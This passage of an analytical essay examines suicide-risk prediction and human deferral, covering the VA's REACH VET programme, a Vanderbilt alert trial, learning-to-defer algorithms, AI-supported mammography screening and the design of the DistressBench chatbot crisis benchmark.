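Each month, Veterans Health Administration (VHA) staff run a model on the health records of everyone who has used VHA care in the past two years. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) describes the model as a logistic regression with 61 variables that estimates each patient's probability of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The variables include previous suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits. An earlier version with 381 variables was about as good at identifying a group of patients at higher risk.

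The model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility. According to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a coordinator at the facility opens the list on an internal dashboard and has a week to assign each veteran to their mental health provider, or to another clinician if they don't have one. The clinician then has another week to look for gaps in the veteran's care, such as missed appointments, contact the veteran, and offer more help.

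The clinician also has to tell veterans that their statistical risk of suicide is raised. Matthew Miller, who runs suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gave a sample of this unscripted conversation in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025): "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". This hand-off is fairly gentle because the caller already works for the veteran's health system and can read the veteran's history, and nobody outside that system learns anything.

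### A threshold set by capacity

VHA flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so the number flagged is fixed, but the probability at the cut-off can vary. If every veteran's risk doubled, the model would flag as many people as before. At the seven facilities GAO examined, each facility's list for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

VHA chose this group after an early study found that its suicide rate was 30 times the average. That justifies starting with these patients, but it doesn't explain why the programme should stop there. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, report that 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.16% of patients ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3% for risk. Both figures are well above the 0.07% a year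 at which Ross and colleagues found safety planning and phone calls cost-effective in primary care. If the estimates from Ross and colleagues held for veterans, cost-effectiveness would favour a lower cut-off, and VHA would contact at least three times as many people.

Staff time is the obvious constraint. David Shulkin, who ordered the roll-out, told Government Executive that VHA had previously lacked an approach that "helped us prioritize where we should focus". Some coordinators said large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) held the number of flags constant when they tested alternative models in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, to avoid adding to clinicians' work.

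The quota only roughly matches capacity because it grows with the number of patients at a facility, not the number of staff. GAO's *VA Suicide Prevention Teams* found that VHA had not evaluated how the growth of its suicide prevention work affected the teams' workload.

A capacity limit can still be sensible if staff can handle only 6,300 patients a month, since someone then has to choose which patients to include. But the model ranks patients by p alone, whereas the cost rule ranks them by peH, the harm a hand-off would avert. These rankings differ if the patients at highest risk already receive everything VHA can offer.

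Some evidence suggests that they do. Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans, and VHA's unpublished evaluations found that the model may mostly identify people who already receive its highest levels of mental health care. But 76% of the veterans identified up to June 2021 had no earlier high-risk flag on their records. One official thought the programme most helped patients such as people newly diagnosed with cancer, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health services. VHA has proposed a pilot that would bring e into the ranking by targeting high-risk patients who show signs of dropping out of care.

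### What the flags catch

Harris and colleagues reconstructed the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened to patients in the following 30 days. The table gives monthly averages.

| | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

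About one flagged patient in 1,850 died by suicide in the month after the flag. Even a perfect model would have had a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. VHA flags 6,276 people, and only 179 patients were going to die by suicide that month, so about 6,100 flags would still go to people who were not. Harris and colleagues put the highest possible PPV at about 2.8%. For suicides and attempts combined, the same calculation gives a maximum of 36%.

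A perfect model would have missed none of the deaths, so the ceiling on PPV does not explain the share missed. For a fixed number of flags, PPV and sensitivity contain the same information. REACH VET's PPV for suicide is 1.9% of its ceiling, and its sensitivity is also 1.9%.

The model ranks patients much better than chance. A randomly chosen 0.1% of patients would include a death about once every five or six months. Its likelihood ratio is about 19, twice the pooled figure for suicide in the previous section, although a stricter cut-off usually produces a higher ratio. The programme misses nearly all deaths mainly because it flags so few people, and because most suicides occur among the millions of patients whose individual risk is lower.

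REACH VET was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, which would make the model look worse than it is. This effect can't be large, because even if REACH VET had halved deaths among flagged patients, the model would still have missed 96% of the deaths that would have occurred without the programme.

Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who cut the model down to 61 variables, told Government Executive that VHA could reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, with the same effort, by applying a different model to patients who had been in hospital. He was describing his own continuing research. Even with that improvement, about 94% of the people who die by suicide would be outside the programme.

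VHA introduced a replacement for the model, the REACH VET 2.0 algorithm, in June 2025, according to slides by VA's John McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, built on data from more than 7 million veterans, that identifies cases better and concentrates risk more. If VHA keeps the cut-off at 0.1% and the suicide rate stays about the same, the 2.8% ceiling applies to this model too.

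Changing what the model predicts might help more. Meerwijk and colleagues retrained the old model to predict suicides and attempts together. Among veterans involved with the criminal legal system, 11.7% of those it flagged attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, compared with 6.8% for the original model. But the two figures come from different years, and Meerwijk and colleagues tested the retrained model on its training data, which inflates the 11.7% figure.

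### Fewer attempts, but no detectable effect on deaths

Patients tend to enter the top 0.1% when they are at their worst, after an attempt or a spell in hospital. Many would improve over the next six months whether or not anyone called, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make even an ineffective programme look effective.

McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by combining three comparisons. They measured how patients' outcomes changed between the six months before a flag and the six months after it. They compared this change with the change among patients from 2014 and 2015 whom the model would have flagged had the programme existed. They then subtracted the corresponding difference between the two periods for patients in the next risk tier, whom VHA did not flag in either period. The result should be the programme's effect, provided that nothing else affected only the top tier.

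The programme's patients completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan. They also had fewer documented suicide attempts. McCarthy and colleagues call this a 5% reduction in probability, but their estimate is that the proportion of patients with a documented attempt fell by five percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Before they adjusted for age and sex, the fall was only two points. The size of the reduction is therefore doubtful, although its direction is encouraging. Clinicians who were paying closer attention may also have recorded attempts that they would once have missed, in which case the true reduction is larger.

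An earlier analysis found no association between the REACH VET programme and deaths by suicide. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) repeated that analysis with more patients and a longer follow-up. Before the programme, patients in the top tier died by suicide within 12 months at 1.34 times the rate of patients in the next tier, and during the programme they did so at 1.68 times the rate. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a hazard ratio of 1.25. A ratio below 1 would suggest that the programme saved lives.

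| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. The 24-month interval is also compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in suicides to a 24% increase. The 12-month result makes a large benefit in the first year look unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

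Some flagged patients also never received the intervention. In December 2018, clinicians tried to contact 86% of flagged patients and reached 71% of those, or about 61% of everyone flagged. By September 2021, according to McCarthy, they were trying to contact 99% and reaching 89% of those. The analyses include every flagged patient, even those nobody reached, so they measure the effect of being flagged rather than the effect of talking with a clinician.

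Dent and colleagues suggest another reason attempts might fall while deaths do not. People who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than people who survive an attempt, and the programme may help them less.

### Why rare deaths make an effect hard to detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. It is very low when the outcome is death by suicide, even in large studies. Among 10,000 flagged veterans, about 28 die by suicide within six months. If the programme prevented one in ten of these deaths, it would save about three people. But the number of deaths in a group this size typically varies by about five through chance alone, so nobody could tell whether the programme had worked.

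Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over 12 months. They had 247,481 observations. REACH VET identified 98,814 different veterans in its first 53 months. At that rate, it would take about 31 years to flag 700,000, half the required number.

Researchers can get more statistical power by counting attempts as well as suicides, since flagged patients had nearly 100 times as many suicides and attempts combined as suicides alone. But the count of attempts depends on what clinicians record, and an effect on attempts may not extend to deaths.

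A large chatbot service would have enough at-risk users for a trial, but it would have more trouble than VHA finding out which of them died. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a service with 500 million weekly users would have 750,000 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. VHA can look up its patients in national death records, but a chatbot company often doesn't know a user's real name.

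### The Vanderbilt trial

VHA sends its coordinators a monthly list, whereas Vanderbilt's system alerts a clinician while the patient is in the clinic. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month test of Vanderbilt's system in neurology clinics. Some neurological disorders raise suicide risk, but these clinics did not routinely screen every patient for it.

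When a patient checked in, a model used their health record to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the system randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. The interruptive alert was a pop-up window that the clinician had to act on or dismiss. The passive alert was a note in the patient's summary panel reading "elevated suicide risk score", which opened the same window if the clinician hovered over it. Both alerts recommended assessing the patient's risk in person.

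The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%.

| | Interruptive | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up was about ten times as likely as the passive alert to lead to a decision to assess. But in nearly half of those cases the notes contained no assessment, so either the clinician didn't do one or nobody recorded it. A year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The pop-up therefore seems to have nearly tripled the rate of documented assessments, while the passive alert did no better than having no alert.

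The trial could not show whether the assessments helped anyone. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. Vanderbilt's records showed no attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but this can explain only part of the gap because the model was also trained on Vanderbilt records. With no recorded attempts among 561 patients, the true rate of recorded attempts was probably below about 0.5%.

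The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated risk in these clinics, so its 2% threshold corresponded to a much lower actual risk. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues had tested the model earlier, in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021), and found that its performance varied between clinical settings and that it needed recalibration before use in a new one.

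### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many alerts, most of them unnecessary, start to dismiss them without much thought. This alert fatigue is the main argument against pop-ups. Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians prefer passive alerts even though they admit they may overlook them. The trial shows how serious that drawback can be, since a passive alert that nobody opens avoids fatigue but does nothing to protect patients.

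Clinicians dismissed or ignored more than half of the pop-ups. Fatigue from this system is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the 71 clinicians saw only about four pop-ups each in six months. They had also received seminars, emails and a training video about the trial. A hospital that used the same alert in every clinic, alongside its drug and laboratory alerts, might well get a response rate below 42%.

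Fatigue makes e depend on the threshold. Suppose Vanderbilt lowered its threshold until the number of pop-ups doubled. If clinicians then acted on fewer than 21% of them, they would do fewer assessments in total. At 30%, they would do more in total, but patients above the original threshold would be worse off because fewer of them would be assessed. The usual cost rule ignores this because it treats each hand-off as a separate decision.

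REACH VET could easily have had a similar problem. GAO found that 72% of its flags up to June 2021 were for veterans the model had already identified, and that the model had flagged more than 1,400 people over 20 times each. VHA requires outreach only after the first flag and lets clinicians decide how to respond to later ones. This avoids a lot of pointless work, but a clinician may overlook a repeat flag that reflects a new crisis.

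### What the results imply about e

For an alert, e is the extra share of cases in which somebody acts, multiplied by the share of harm that acting averts. At Vanderbilt, the pop-up raised documented assessments by 14 percentage points, from 8% to 22%. If every assessment averted all of the harm, e would be about 0.14. If each averted a fifth of it, e would be about 0.028, and the threshold would have to be roughly 36 times as high as for an alert with an e of 1. The passive alert's e was close to zero, so it might not justify even the tiny burden it imposed. These figures rely on a comparison with the previous year, and some clinicians may have assessed patients without recording it.

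REACH VET provides evidence on the whole process from flag to outcome. The fall in the proportion of patients with an attempt estimates p × e, the quantity used in the cost rule. The programme is therefore worthwhile if handling a flagged patient costs less than 5% of the harm of an attempt, or less than 2% on the unadjusted estimate. A few phone calls and an extra appointment would easily meet either standard. So e is probably positive for attempts, and large enough to matter.

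For deaths, the 24-month figures are consistent with e from about 0.3 to somewhat below zero. But a benefit too small for these studies to detect could still justify the programme. If a flag averted 10% of suicides over six months, VHA would prevent one death for about every 3,600 patients flagged. At Ross and colleagues' cost of $172 per patient for an extra appointment and follow-up calls, that is about $620,000 per death prevented. This would be good value by their standard of $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year if each person saved gained a little over four years in good health. The average flagged veteran was about 50 years old. The true cost of REACH VET may be quite different, and nobody has shown that it averts 10% of suicides. Still, "no association with mortality" is weak evidence against a cheap hand-off, though it would be a much more serious objection to an expensive or coercive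 one.

A randomised trial in three large US health systems may provide better evidence on e. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a comparison of usual care with care that adds a suicide-risk model. In usual care, the process may stop as soon as a patient skips the depression questionnaire or denies having suicidal thoughts.

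## Algorithms that learn when to defer to a human

The VHA and Vanderbilt models flagged patients by predicted risk alone, although how much a flag helped also depended on the clinician who received it. Machine-learning researchers have developed rules that take the human into account. They use the term deferral for a model leaving a decision to a specific human. The idea grew out of abstention, in which a model gives no answer because it is too uncertain.

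### Chow's rule for abstention

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace the field back to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule needs one number, d, which is the cost of abstaining on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose the model gives its most probable class a probability of p_max. Answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, and abstaining costs d, so the model should abstain when

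p_max < 1 − d.

With two classes, "dangerous" and "safe", this divides the probability of danger into three ranges. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example d = 0.2. The model answers "dangerous" above 0.8 and "safe" below 0.2, and abstains in between. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. If d is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

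*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the probabilities that Chow's rule relies on cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in these probabilities stop the rule from being optimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds are an obvious option for a crisis detector, since its developers will have far fewer dangerous conversations than safe ones to train it on, and the errors in its probabilities are unlikely to be the same at the high and low ends of the scale.

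The larger limitation is that d is the same for every case, even though human reviewers are better at some cases than others. A constant d would be reasonable if abstaining triggered a laboratory test with a fixed price and a reliable result.

### Taking the human's errors into account

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the decision to defer depend on how good the human is at the case in question. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is especially good at some other condition, the model should defer on it more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

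In their set-up, the system incurs the model's loss when the model answers and the human's loss when it passes. They prove that Chow's kind of abstention is the special case in which the human's loss is constant. The human may also have information that the model lacks. If the human is biased against some group of people, the model should defer less often on that group. A crisis service could face the same problem if its model understood a teenager's slang and its reviewers did not.

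Madras and colleagues found that deferring improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the decision-makers were biased or inconsistent. But they simulated those decision-makers, partly because data on real decisions were hard to obtain.

### How to train a system to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. The system has two parts. A classifier h predicts the class of a case x, and a rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 0 for the classifier and r(x) = 1 for the human. If y is the true class and m is the human's answer, the system loss is

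L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The first term counts the classifier's mistakes on cases it keeps, and the second counts the human's mistakes on deferred cases. The loss is therefore the error rate of the whole system.

The best possible rule follows directly. The classifier should choose the most probable class, and the system should defer when

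P(m = y | x) ≥ p_max,

meaning that the human is at least as likely to be right about this case as the classifier. If the classifier is 70% sure and the human is right about 80% of similar cases, the system defers.

Nobody can train a neural network on this loss directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the list of classes, so that a model with two real classes has three outputs. The network gives each output a share q, and the shares sum to 1. The surrogate loss for one case is

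−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer.

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the true class gets a larger share. The second term shrinks as "defer" gets a larger share, but it applies only if the human answered this case correctly. If the human was wrong, only the first term remains, so training raises the share of the true class and lowers the share of "defer".

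Mozannar and Sontag prove that this surrogate is consistent, so a model flexible enough to minimise it fully will follow the best rule. At the minimum, each class's share is its true probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the share for "defer" is P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. In the example with class probabilities of 70% and 30% and a human who is right 80% of the time, the classes get 39% and 17% and "defer" gets 44%. The system defers because "defer" has the largest share.

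Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier jointly with the rejector can work better than the simpler method of training the classifier alone, estimating the human's accuracy separately, and comparing the two. In their example, the human is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one.

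*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves that the possible advantage of training the classifier and rejector jointly shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the rejector. For a crisis detector built on a large language model, the simpler method of training them separately may therefore perform almost as well.

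### Estimating how often the human is right

In the example, the human has an 80% chance of being right, but the share for "defer" is 44%. Dividing the share by one minus itself gives the correct figure (0.444/0.556 = 0.8). But if training produces a "defer" share above one half, this formula gives a probability above 100%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested a model that estimates a human's chance of being right. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and simulated a human who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The model's estimate was above 100% for 39.4% of test images. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the average gap between the human's estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

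Verma and Nalisnick replace the shared outputs with separate yes-or-no questions. The model estimates the probability that the case belongs to each class and, separately, the probability that the human is right. Each estimate passes through its own function, which keeps it between 0 and 100%. This one-vs-all method reduced the gap to 3.01 points with no loss of accuracy, and they prove that it is consistent.

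If every mistake is equally serious, the system only has to pick the largest output, and poor calibration may do no harm. Calibration matters more when some mistakes are worse than others, as in crisis detection, because the system then has to multiply the probability of each mistake by its severity. Crisis data are also scarce and severely imbalanced between classes, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-vs-all methods may falter under either condition.

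In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) criticize one-vs-all for treating the classes as unrelated questions when exactly one class is correct. Their method keeps shared outputs for the classes and gives each human a separate yes-or-no output. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this method beat the Mozannar and Sontag type of loss in all 36 matched comparisons. But Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images in every class, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a class that makes up 0.1% of cases.

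### Why accuracy is the wrong target for rare dangers

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are dangerous and a model cannot tell which ones. If it always answers "safe", it is right 99.9% of the time. A human reviewer who catches 99% of dangerous conversations and clears 99% of safe ones is right 99% of the time. A rule that defers only when the human is more likely to be right therefore never defers.

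In a million conversations, the model misses all 1,000 dangerous ones, while the reviewer would catch 990. But the reviewer would also raise 9,990 false alarms. With the 10 missed cases, that makes 10,000 mistakes, so the reviewer's error rate is ten times the model's. Likewise, a reviewer who clears every conversation without reading it is 99.9% accurate, so a system trained to minimise errors would choose that reviewer over the careful one.

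A model that can distinguish between conversations does better. With the same reviewer, the accuracy rule defers whenever the probability of danger is between 1% and 99%. It would defer on the conversations flagged by the hypothetical detector from earlier sections, because 8% of those are dangerous. But it would never defer when the probability of danger is 0.9%, no matter how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

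The solution is to compare expected costs instead of chances of being right. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed case 100, and let a be the cost of having the reviewer read a conversation. Suppose also that acting on a dangerous case averts all of the harm. For a conversation with probability of danger p and the same reviewer as before, the options are:

| Decision | Expected cost | Cost at p = 0.1% if reading is free |
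|---|---|---|
| Treat as safe | 100p | 0.100 |
| Act without a reviewer | 1 − p | 0.999 |
| Defer to the reviewer | 100p × 0.01 + (1 − p) × 0.01 + a | 0.011 |

Deferring now gives the lowest loss, even for a model that cannot tell conversations apart, as long as having a human read a conversation adds a loss of less than 0.089 units, about an eleventh of the loss from a false alarm. The cost rule therefore defers every conversation in this example, whereas the accuracy rule deferred none.

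The loss from reading is unlikely to be that small. If it is half the loss from a false alarm (a = 0.5), the system should defer when the probability of danger is between about 0.5% and 25%. Below that range, the loss from reading exceeds the loss it prevents. Above it, the system should act at once, because the reviewer's time and occasional misses outweigh the false alarms the reviewer would prevent. If the reviewer rarely raises false alarms, the lower limit is close to the earlier threshold c/(eH), where e is the reviewer's sensitivity.

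Mozannar and Sontag's framework can handle unequal costs. In the general version of their surrogate, each output's log term is weighted by the highest cost of any option minus that output's own cost. If a = 0.5 and the reviewer judged a dangerous conversation correctly, answering "safe" costs 100, "dangerous" costs 0 and "defer" costs 0.5, so the weights are 0, 100 and 99.5. For a safe conversation that the reviewer judged correctly, the weights are 1, 0 and 0.5. Dangerous conversations then account for about 12% of the total weight in training, although they are 0.1% of the data.

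The proof of consistency also covers this version, but in practice training now depends heavily on a few examples. One conversation wrongly labelled dangerous has about as much weight as 130 safe ones.

### The imbalance that recent work corrects

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, despite its title. They study systems that route each case to one of several existing "experts", which may be humans or models. If one expert is best for most cases, the router may learn to choose it almost every time and neglect a specialist who is better at a few. They write that the imbalance they correct "concerns experts, not class labels".

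The MILD method treats the choice of expert as a classification problem and gives each expert its own confidence margin, the amount by which its score has to beat the others during training. It was tested on four image datasets and on routing exam questions between language models of different sizes. In the language-model test, MILD sent more questions to small, cheap models where they were good enough, while an older method overused an expensive general one.

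A crisis service with many general reviewers and one specialist in eating disorders could have this imbalance, and its router might learn to ignore the specialist. The two kinds of imbalance could also overlap. Suppose the service counts the automated answer "safe" as one expert and the reviewer as another. The automated answer will usually be the better choice because most conversations are safe, and MILD might help the router learn when to choose the reviewer. Cortes and colleagues did not test this case. Someone would still have to set the penalty for a missed case, and MILD cannot supply the dangerous examples that the data lack.

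Cortes and colleagues also criticise the common remedy for imbalance, which is to duplicate rare cases or discard common ones. That remedy makes the training data differ from the cases the system will handle, as happened with some of the suicide models.

### The data that crisis services lack

Each training example for a deferral system consists of the case, the human's decision on it and the correct answer. Crisis services have trouble getting all three for enough dangerous conversations.

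At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample has to include about 100,000 conversations to contain 100 dangerous ones. If reviewers took ten minutes over each conversation, reading the sample would take almost 17,000 hours. Even then, if they caught 90 of the 100, their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The deferral rule depends on how good the reviewers are at each kind of case, so an overall estimate isn't detailed enough.

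Charusaie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a particular human to label all of a system's training data. They suggest two ways to reduce the number of human decisions needed. A developer can train the classifier on all the cases with known correct answers and the rejector on the smaller set with human decisions. The developer can also use active learning, in which an algorithm selects the cases likely to be most informative about the human's errors and requests decisions only on those. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, assuming that they make similar mistakes.

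These methods reduce the number of human decisions a developer needs, but they still require correct labels. A crisis service could find dangerous conversations faster by having reviewers read only what its detector flags, but it would then learn nothing about how reviewers handle the conversations the detector misses.

The truth about a user's state of mind is the hardest part of the training data to obtain. If a company used its reviewers' verdicts as the truth, m would equal y in every example, and the reviewers would appear never to be wrong. A system trained to minimise errors would then learn to defer every case, because no classifier could do better than a perfect human. A panel of clinicians would be a better but still imperfect standard.

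### CoDoC and the truth in cancer screening

In breast-cancer screening, a biopsy can confirm whether a patient has cancer, and many cancers that everyone missed are found later, so researchers have been able to train and test deferral on real clinicians' decisions. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) introduces CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that decides whether to accept a diagnostic model's reading of an image or defer to a clinician.

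CoDoC learns when to defer from the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis in each past case. It does not use the images. It compares the accuracy of the model and the clinicians at each score. It typically accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between. This resembles the three zones of Chow's rule, but the boundaries depend on how well the clinicians did.

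Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022) avoided the problem with accuracy by training CoDoC to optimise a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, with a setting for how much each matters. Sensitivity depends only on the women with cancer and specificity only on those without, so the large number of healthy women cannot dominate the result.

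Researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
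| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the two CoDoC rows, the cases that CoDoC defers go to double reading. With the setting that favours specificity, the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and Cemgil report 25% fewer false positives than under standard practice, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It improved three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring gained nothing, even when the researchers let CoDoC train on the test data. Before building a deferral system, a crisis service should therefore check that its reviewers are better than its detector on some identifiable group of conversations.

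CoDoC needs little data. Its developers fitted the English version to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and a version for an American hospital to data with only 26 cancers. It can learn from so few because it uses a single score and leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. A crisis service could copy the design with a few hundred dangerous conversations, provided it had confirmed that they were dangerous. But CoDoC relies entirely on the score. If a user disguised their intent and the detector scored the conversation as very likely safe, a system like CoDoC would probably not hand it to a human.

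All of these results come from historical data. Clinicians did not use CoDoC in practice, so the tests could not show whether they would read cases differently if they knew a system had sent them only the difficult ones.

### The Swedish trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a Swedish trial that tested a simpler routing rule in live screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1%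 of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

This is very different from learned deferral, because at least one radiologist read every examination and the rule did not model how good the radiologists were. Like REACH VET, the rule directed extra attention to a fixed share of cases. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks.

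*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that screening missed, called interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

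| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same number of false alarms. Its effect on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is less certain. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%.

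Even here, the count of cancers is incomplete. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the standard group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported screening found early, and whose counterparts in the standard group had not yet been detected or never would be. If many of those counterparts were going to be detected after the follow-up ended, the 73.8% figure overstates the share of cancers that standard reading catches.

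A chatbot company could randomly assign conversations to two routing rules in the same way. Doctors found cancer in about 8 in 1,000 women in the AI-supported group. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were dangerous, a company would need about 850,000 conversations, eight times the number of women in the trial, to include a similar number of dangerous cases. A large service could collect that many quickly, but it would have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm true alarms or of a cancer registry to reveal missed cases. Records of suicides and hospital-treated self-harm would reveal only some of the missed cases.

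## Chatbots in simulated crises

Researchers have no definitive test for how much danger a real user is in. They can partly make up for this by writing the user's messages themselves, because they then know how much danger the imaginary user is in. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models this way for Scale AI, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers.

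### How DistressBench works

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. These messages stay the same whatever the model replies, and only the model's last reply counts towards its score.

Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the number for the US crisis line, 988. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight its replies earn.

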